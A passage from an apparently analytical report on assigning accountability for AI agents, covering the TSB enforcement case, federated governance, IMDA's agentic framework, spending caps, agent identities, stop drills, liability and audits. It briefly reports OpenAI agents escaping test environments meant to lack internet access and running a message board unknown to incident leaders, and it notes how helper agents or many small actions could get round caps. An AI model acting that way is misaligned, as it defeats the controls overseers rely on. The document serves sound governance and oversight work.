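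| Contracts that met the PRA's outsourcing rules | TSB also had to oversee the work |
| SABIS's ability to deliver | Services that had already moved to the new system had run into problems, but TSB didn't formally reassess SABIS |

Abarca and another senior manager shared the duty to comply with the outsourcing rules. Without a written division of that duty, each might have blamed the other, but the statement of responsibilities assigned SABIS to Abarca.

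He also had influence over the outcome. He had played a key part in postponing the move from November 2017. TSB could hardly go back to the Lloyds system once it had switched. The remaining tests finished on 17 April, the day he signed his attestation, so he could have asked for a new letter before the board met on the 18th.

The PRA didn't find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then cut it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million. The settlement also means no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

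### Who answers for AI

Regulators have said that the same duty covers AI. David Geale of the FCA told a parliamentary committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm AI causes, according to the recruiter FD Capital's guide, *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*. But the regime has no specific responsibility for AI that firms must assign to someone, so they have to work out for themselves who is accountable, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out.

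More than one person may be answerable. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* explains that, at larger firms, the FCA places technology, including AI, within the chief operations and risk functions, and also expects managers to answer for AI used in their own areas. If the lender were a large British bank, its credit agent could therefore be the responsibility of the executive in charge of cards, the chief operating officer and the chief risk officer, even though the regime is meant to identify one person.

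The FCA has consulted on whether to prescribe a single responsibility for AI, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. A single responsibility would end the overlap, but it could go to somebody with no authority over the business that uses the system. Leaving it with the executive in charge of cards seems better, as long as the lender records what the other two must do for her.

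It is also unclear what she would have to do. The House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. The FCA responded in October with *AI in financial services* (2026), which contains 20 short case studies and no new requirements.

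The FCA advises senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and to seek expertise where they need it, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. This mostly restates the "reasonable steps" test. Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that the findings do little to clarify what regulators expect. The FCA has a reason to be vague, since a fixed list of steps would soon be out of date and some managers would do only what was on it. But a manager whose model changes every week still can't tell how often she has to test it.

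The TSB case is a better guide than the case studies, although it didn't involve AI. In the latest survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had built themselves, but only 24% did for AI from outside suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that most firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for AI they hadn't built. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important. A manager who approves such a system based on a letter and a compliant contract is in much the same position as Abarca.

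She would have less influence over her supplier, though. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB and built the system specifically for it, whereas a large model provider can ignore one bank's questions. Reasonable steps would then mostly have to be things the bank can do itself, such as testing the agent on its own customers' records.

### Whether the regime changes behaviour

The evidence on the regime's effects comes mostly from the firms and regulators involved. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, most of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* reports that firms have since told the regulators it is broadly effective but unnecessarily burdensome. Firms can judge the burden well, but they have an interest in saying that their own managers behave better.

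The regime reached banks in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019, so a stronger study could compare failures at firms already covered with failures at firms not yet covered. It would be hard to find a type of failure that both groups have and report in the same way.

Penalties have been rare. Abarca's was the first for breaking the conduct rules specific to senior managers, seven years after the regime began and almost five after the failure. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* cites an FCA reply showing 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. Penalties may be rare because managers are careful or because regulators find it hard to prove that they aren't.

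The fine was also only about a tenth of one year's income. If a manager in Abarca's position thought she had a 5% chance of such a fine, her expected loss would be about £4,000, which a bonus for launching on time could easily exceed. This estimate leaves out the damage to her career, which would probably worry her more.

The government and both regulators now want to halve the regime's burden, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. In April 2026 they made changes to statements of responsibilities, among other things, but kept the principle of individual accountability. Further changes need legislation. In *PS26/6*, Forvis Mazars expects these to remove the certification rules from statute, including the requirement to recertify staff annually.

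Those rules cover people below senior management whose work could cause serious harm. In an organisation where discretion has moved to the people who design systems, those people may make some of the most important decisions. The regulators could replace the statutory rules with more proportionate ones, so the effect will depend on what they keep.

### How many organisations have an accountable person

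In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of firms reported having an accountable person for their AI framework. But most firms also reported three or more accountable people or bodies, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024).

The 2026 survey also found that 84% of firms have a central forum for governing AI or model risk. This figure is easy to confuse with the earlier one, but it doesn't show how many firms make one named person answerable. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms and don't describe the whole sector.

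Outside finance, the figures are weaker. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports two figures from 2025. In a survey of 2,025 office workers in the US and the UK by the software company Asana, a third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. A report from the American business school Wharton found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI.

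ITPro treats the Wharton figure as support for Asana's, but they measure different things. A company may have a chief AI officer whom most of its staff have never heard of. Another may have no such role, but everyone in its claims department knows that the head of claims answers for the software. Asana's question is more useful for a company that wants to hear about faults quickly, and the company could ask its own staff the same question in an afternoon.

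### The arguments for and against

When one named person is answerable, people know whom to warn. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders in charge of incidents didn't. If everyone had known who owned the test, the responders could have called that person. But the named person can also block a warning. Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran Robodebt, told staff to stop preparing legal advice on it. Staff therefore need another route, such as internal audit, for warnings about the owner.

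One person can also stop a system faster than a committee that meets every quarter. She may stop it too readily if she takes the blame for any harm but doesn't bear the cost of lost business. If her bonus depends on growth, she may wait too long. It would be better to judge her on both the harm and the lost business, using the information she had when she decided.

The most serious objection is that organisations may name people who have little power, which was a common complaint among the technology chiefs in IBM's survey. The reasonable steps test gives such a manager some protection, because a regulator can't fairly expect her to do something beyond her power, though it might still ask whether she requested that power. But the test protects only the manager, and the customer would still have the wrong credit limit.

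Personal liability can also encourage defensive paperwork. TSB's identical attestations suggest that executives were completing a form, not describing what they had found. The PRA penalised Abarca for relying on one of these documents, so paperwork alone isn't a reliable defence. But it also criticised him for not requesting an updated letter. A manager worried about liability might conclude that she needs more letters, when she would learn more from testing the system.

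Finally, the named person may become a moral crumple zone, especially if she is a junior employee whose name is next to a system on the register. Abarca was a well-paid executive who managed the whole programme, and the PRA fined the bank as well, so he doesn't fit that description. But TSB's board accepted one paragraph about its most important supplier without having the letter in its papers. Treating the case as one man's mistake would overlook what the board could have done differently.

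LSI's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), a business school article, argues for named roles instead of broad councils. It suggests naming who owns the business outcome, model risk, data quality and incident response, and who can pause the system. This is clearer than a committee, but if five people fill those roles, somebody still has to settle their disagreements.

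### What the lender's owner would need

At the lender, the best candidate is probably the executive in charge of credit cards, because the product team already reports to her. A chief AI officer could advise her and run tests, but would have to negotiate with the product team over every change. The executive would need these powers:

| Power | How she could use it |
|---|---|
| See the agent's instructions, logs and results, and order any breakdown | Find the fall in limits for self-employed customers after the first monthly revision |
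| Approve or reject every change of instructions, including "tuning" | Have staff test the change on past customers' records before it takes effect |
| Stop the agent without anyone's consent | Freeze limits the same day and restore the old ones |
| Set reviewers' workload and pay for tests | Give the case reviewer ten minutes per case and plant mistakes to see how many she catches |
| Refuse a supplier or suspend its data | Stop using income figures that the data supplier can't match to the right person |
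| Take a dispute straight to the board, with no loss of pay for having stopped the agent | Keep the agent off while the product team argues about its growth target |

She would also need a deputy with the same power to stop the agent, because it runs while she is asleep or on holiday. And the lender would have to decide beforehand what happens to customers when the agent is off. If nobody has planned for that, she will hesitate to stop it.

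Her growth target is the main argument against choosing her. The lender could stop tying her bonus to it, or let the chief risk officer stop the agent too. Accountability stays almost as clear when a second person can stop the agent, as long as only the owner can restart it.

The lender can check whether the named person has real authority by asking her, without warning, to stop the agent on an ordinary working day. If she first has to call the product team for permission, the lender has named the wrong person or given her too little power.

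## Matching authority to accountability at each step

Even if the executive in charge of credit cards can stop the agent without anyone's consent, she can't personally watch the risk score, the instructions, the case reviews and the suppliers. Another remedy, usually called federated governance, is to leave the decisions divided among many teams and give each team enough power over its own part to be accountable for it. The centre sets limits on what the teams can do and checks the results.

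*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the same term for separate organisations that share agreed rules. None of them can overrule the others, whereas a board can overrule its own teams or take powers back from them.

### What each team needs

A team can fairly answer for its part of a decision only if it can choose how that part works, see the results and stop it. At the lender, the division might look like this:

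| Part of the decision | Who answers for it | What they decide | What they need to see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Data science team | The score's design and inputs | Defaults and credit limits by customer group | The current score, by restoring the previous version |
| Instructions | Product team | The wording, within central limits | The effect of each change on past customers | Any new instruction |
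| Review of large increases | Case reviewers' manager | How reviewers work and how many cases each one gets | How many planted mistakes they catch | The flow of new cases |
| Outside data | Supplier manager | Which records the agent may use | How often customers prove a record wrong | A supplier's data feed |

The lender's product team could already change and stop the agent, but it never saw how its instruction affected self-employed customers. The reviewers' manager can work out that three minutes per case is too short, but has no authority to slow the flow of cases.

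Even if every team runs its own part well, the combination can do harm. Suppose the executive committee has to approve any change that lowers average credit limits for an employment group by more than 10%. The data scientists revise the score to treat irregular income as riskier, which lowers limits for the self-employed by 8%. The product team has the same idea and rewrites an instruction, which lowers them by another 8%. Neither team needs approval, but together they have cut these limits by about 15%. The committee therefore has to apply the 10% threshold to the combined effect of the changes as well as to each change.

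Letting more teams switch off the whole agent also makes needless shutdowns more frequent. If five teams each switched it off needlessly on a random 2% of days, the agent would be off on nearly 10% of days. It is better if each team can stop only its own part and has a fallback, such as the previous score.

Federated governance puts decisions with the people who know most about them, but it doesn't make those people share the governing body's goals. A team with a growth target, for example, will use its powers to pursue that target.

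### A group with more than 50 business units

From June 2024 to May 2025, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues assessed AI governance at a multinational with more than 50 business units, in industries such as retail and hospitality (*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, 2025). Each unit had its own data systems and decided for itself which AI systems to build and use. Five of the nine researchers worked for the luxury goods group LVMH and the other four for Stanford University.

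The multinational's charter of principles, such as fairness, privacy and explainability, formally applied to every unit, but the group was still developing a way to check compliance. The charter's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone in the unit championed it. Some units measured their models' fairness, while others looked only at performance. Teams had tools for testing fairness but often didn't know which measures suited their systems.

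Information didn't travel well in the other direction either. High-risk projects often had no single route for escalation. A unit might deal with an incident without telling the rest of the group, so another unit could make the same mistake. The group had distributed the decisions, but its centre had issued principles instead of limits and couldn't yet check the results.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose three layers to fix this. The centre sets minimum standards, including defined roles and a checklist for identifying high-risk uses. Central teams supply tools, training and simple reporting. The business units apply these standards and resources to their own systems, monitor them and report incidents.

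They also advise companies to "prioritize visibility over control", so that the centre knows where units use AI and how they evaluate it without prescribing every step. This would help with the first part of central control, which is knowing what happens. But they don't specify who can stop a unit's system. If the centre can't, it could see a fault but only complain about it, like the lender's compliance staff after launch.

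The evidence is only descriptive. The researchers relied on interviews, written answers and documents, and did not examine code or test any models. Practice seemed more consistent where the company had defined responsibilities explicitly, but well-run units may be better both at defining responsibilities and at working consistently. The study excluded AI from outside suppliers, and the researchers haven't tested their three layers.

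They do observe that, when results are checked, people are more open if the assessment looks like a chance to learn than if it looks like an audit. A centre that punishes every bad result it finds may hear about fewer of them.

### What Singapore suggests for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their AI agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

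In IMDA's example of how to divide the work, senior leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for and what data the agents can access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set basic protections and try to break them, and users follow the rules and report faults.

The list assigns duties but doesn't give anyone the power to stop an agent. The framework recommends procedures for taking agents offline elsewhere, but a company that copied the list could have very clear responsibilities and still argue about who may use those procedures.

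The framework includes examples that companies supplied themselves. Dayos, which sells business automation software, sorts its own IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the simplest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly checks a sample. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve what the agent proposes. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos reports how much it saved on licences but not how many mistakes the agent makes.

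IMDA suggests that minor changes, such as refinements to an agent's prompt (its written instructions), may need only a light review, while a new model may need a full one. The product team's rewrite was a refinement to a prompt, so this suggestion could have let the lender's bad instruction through. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment, and credit limits could count as high-stakes, so the level of review depends heavily on who classifies the change. The lender shouldn't leave that classification to the team that wants the change. It could instead classify changes by how much they would have altered past customers' limits.

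### Limits that the connected systems enforce

A company can instruct an agent not to do something, or it can set up the systems connected to the agent to block the action. IMDA prefers the second option, especially for riskier actions, because an agent may not follow its instructions. If the payment system rejects every refund above £50, an agent that misreads its instructions still can't pay out £500 in a single refund.

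An agent with a cap of £50 per refund can still pay out £20,000 by making 500 refunds of £40, so the company also needs a cap on the total. With a limit of £2,000 a day, the agent would have to stop after 50 such refunds. But if every agent has its own daily limit, an agent that starts nine helpers can pay out £20,000 a day together with them. The daily cap should therefore apply to the account the money comes from.

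A total cap can also delay legitimate payments. If a billing fault overcharges 3,000 customers by £10 each, the company owes them £30,000, and a cap of £2,000 a day would spread the refunds over 15 days. Someone has to be able to raise the cap, preferably someone who doesn't also run the team with the backlog.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells secure data processing, uses an AI agent to calculate and pay its own employees' salaries, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the director's authorisation. If base salaries came to £500,000 and the margin was 5%, the agent could transfer at most £525,000. The cap wouldn't detect a salary paid to the wrong employee, so the company still needs other checks.

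Limits can also contain a supplier's mistakes. By default, the drug company MSD restricts agents built into suppliers' software to that software. MSD gives up some useful automation, but it doesn't have to rely on each supplier having tested its agent with everyone else's products.

The lender's committee could have the card system reject any set of increases that would take total credit above a certain amount. The committee would need a different rule for cuts, such as holding back any monthly revision that lowers a group's average limit by more than 10%. That rule would have stopped the fall in self-employed customers' limits, but only if somebody had thought to group customers by type of employment.

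Enforced limits can also fail. OpenAI meant its test environments to have no internet access, but its agents got out anyway. For OpenClaw, the open-source agent software, IMDA advises trying forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. The lender could do the same with its own agent.

### Whose authority an agent is using

If a refund goes wrong, the company needs to know which agent issued it and who authorized the agent to do so. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity, issued and tracked by a central system. The company should link each identity to a department, a human user or a supervising agent. Linking to a supervising agent works only if that agent is itself linked to a person or a department, because software can't be held accountable.

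The company should also record what each agent may do and who gave it permission. A useful record for the refund agent would include:

- the person who granted the permission, and whom the agent acts for
- the permitted actions, with the caps for each refund and for the total
- when the permission expires
- whether the agent can pass it on to another agent.

IMDA recommends that, by default, an agent's permissions cover only what its task requires, expire after a set time and not be transferable. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a case reviewer can approve increases of up to £5,000, an agent working for her shouldn't be able to approve one of £6,000. But twenty reviewers could each authorise the same agent, which might then approve far more increases than they could check together.

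Current identity systems aren't very good at matching authority to accountability. Most assume a single user with fixed permissions, but an agent may act for several people with different permissions or start other agents to help it. IMDA describes its recommendations as interim practices until better standards exist.

Good records would mainly help after something had gone wrong. They could have led the lender's regulator to the product team in minutes, but the instruction would still have cut people's limits.

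### Practising how to stop an agent

Someone with permission to stop an agent may still not be able to do it properly. At the lender, staff would have to:

1. withdraw the agent's credentials, so that connected systems reject its requests
2. find and stop any helpers it has started
3. cancel changes that are waiting to take effect
4. switch to a fallback, such as leaving every credit limit where it is
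5. reverse the changes that were wrong.

Finishing the first step at 9:05 doesn't really stop the agent if 3,000 changes already in the queue take effect at noon. A written procedure can easily leave out the queue, and a drill on an ordinary day would reveal the omission. Even OpenAI overlooked a running model when it shut down its research models after the Hugging Face attack.

IMDA also recommends refusing an agent's actions by default when the people who should approve them can't be reached. It warns that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand, so a drill should also test whether people can take over.

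### Whether liability makes companies take more care

A board can order its own teams to adopt these measures, but it can't order other companies to. The law can influence all the companies involved by determining who pays for harm. Joint and several liability lets a victim claim her whole loss from one company, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. Enterprise liability makes an organisation pay for harm caused by its activities, without the victim having to prove which employee or department was at fault. Some lawyers would extend this rule by treating companies that run a system together as one enterprise.

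Both rules make it easier for victims to get compensation, but it is less clear that they make anyone more careful. In the example of Holmström's model, five teams shared a loss of 100, and none of them would pay 30 for the check that would have prevented it. Suppose the teams are instead five companies, any of which could run the check, and the customer recovers the full 100 from one of them, the lender. If the lender then recovers 20 from each of the others, each company loses only 20, so the check still isn't worth 30 to any of them.

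Other ways of settling the loss give different results:

| How the companies settle the loss | What each expects to lose | Would anyone pay 30 for the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | No |
| Equal shares, but two of them are bankrupt | About 33 for each of the other three | Yes, if it expects the others not to |
| Shares based on fault, with 60% for the lender | 60 for the lender, 10 for each of the others | The lender would |
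| No claims against one another, and the customer sues one at random | 20 on average | No |
| No claims against one another, and the customer always sues the lender | 100 for the lender, nothing for the others | The lender would |

Dividing the loss among the companies by fault seems best in principle, because a court could put most of it on whichever company could have prevented it most cheaply. But the court would have to find out who did what, so the companies would face the many hands problem that the customer had avoided. Their contracts may also cap what they can recover from one another, whatever the court thinks is fair.

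If customers always sue the lender and it can't recover anything from its suppliers, the lender has a strong reason to check for faults, but the suppliers have no reason to look, even for faults that only they can find.

Enterprise liability puts the whole loss of 100 on one party, which would gain 70 by paying for the check. If that party is the lender, its board can order the check or charge the entire loss to one team. If the board does neither, the teams share the loss and the incentive problem returns inside the company. Five independent companies that the law treats as one enterprise have no common board to order the check, so they would have to negotiate.

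Neither rule therefore solves the problem of shared losses on its own. Under each rule, whoever expects to pay first has a reason to solve it by running checks, choosing suppliers carefully or insisting on better contracts. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get better contracts.

### Outside checks adopted in 2026

A board may wrongly believe that its controls work, which is a good reason to have an outsider test them. In 2026, Illinois and the White House each introduced outside checks for developers of the most advanced AI models. These checks would affect the lender's model provider but not the lender.

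Illinois passed the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits of developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary material, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking.

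The audit largely checks whether the developer has followed a safety framework that it wrote itself, so it could become the kind of audit Michael Power criticised. However, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor could test empowerment by asking those staff to show that they can stop a model, but might only collect their job descriptions.

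The law targets catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Fines can't exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for later ones. For any developer the audits cover, $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence.

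The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is broader but voluntary. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes what they find. The accord carries no penalties, no agency supervises it, and it leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from strict standards, but without them a company could satisfy the accord by hiring an undemanding auditor.

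The signatories told the White House on 3 December that they would form the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim for their board committees to meet by the same date. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. These dates are targets, and there are no audit results yet.

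Anthropic has also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in September 2026. Evaluators who worked there all year would see much more than the three people who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They might have heard about the agents' message board in May. But they would face the conflict Thompson described between inside knowledge and independence, and would need a way to reach the company's board when staff ignored them. It is unclear whether either company has embedded anyone yet.

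### How the remedies compare

Most of the evidence for these remedies shows what organisations do or have promised to do, but not whether customers get fewer wrong decisions as a result. The table also includes the single named person, for comparison.

| Remedy | Mechanism it addresses | Precondition | Evidence | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team powers with central limits | Teams answer for things they can't see or change | The centre checks the combined result | Descriptive: interviews at one multinational and companies' own examples | The centre issues principles but can't check or stop anything |
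| One named person | Everyone assumes someone else will act | She has real power over the system | The TSB case, and views of firms and regulators | She takes the blame for a system she can't change |
| Enforced limits | People can't review every action | A fixed rule can describe the danger | Descriptive: official advice and companies' own examples | Many small actions or helper agents get round the cap |
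| Agent identities and delegation records | Nobody can trace an action to its source | Every agent is in the central system | Descriptive: official advice, with standards still developing | Some agents stay outside the system |
| Tested stop procedures | The power to stop exists only on paper | Staff have a workable fallback | OpenAI's overlooked model shows the need, not the benefit | The drill leaves out helpers or queued changes |
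| Joint and several liability | Victims can't trace the company at fault | At least one liable company can pay | A simple model and legal reasoning | The companies divide the loss into small shares again |
| Enterprise liability | Victims can't identify the department at fault | A board can assign the loss to one team | A simple model and legal reasoning | The organisation pays and no team changes |
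| Outside audits and evaluators | Procedures look better than they work | Outsiders have access, skill and independence | Too early to judge; New York's audits of hiring tools are a warning | Auditors check documents and never test the controls |

Some of these remedies depend on others. The lender has to identify a group of agents before it can apply one cap to them, and someone has to plan a drill before an auditor can observe it. The lender could start with a limit on cuts to any group's average and a monthly check of the results, because it can do both with its own data and without any supplier's agreement.
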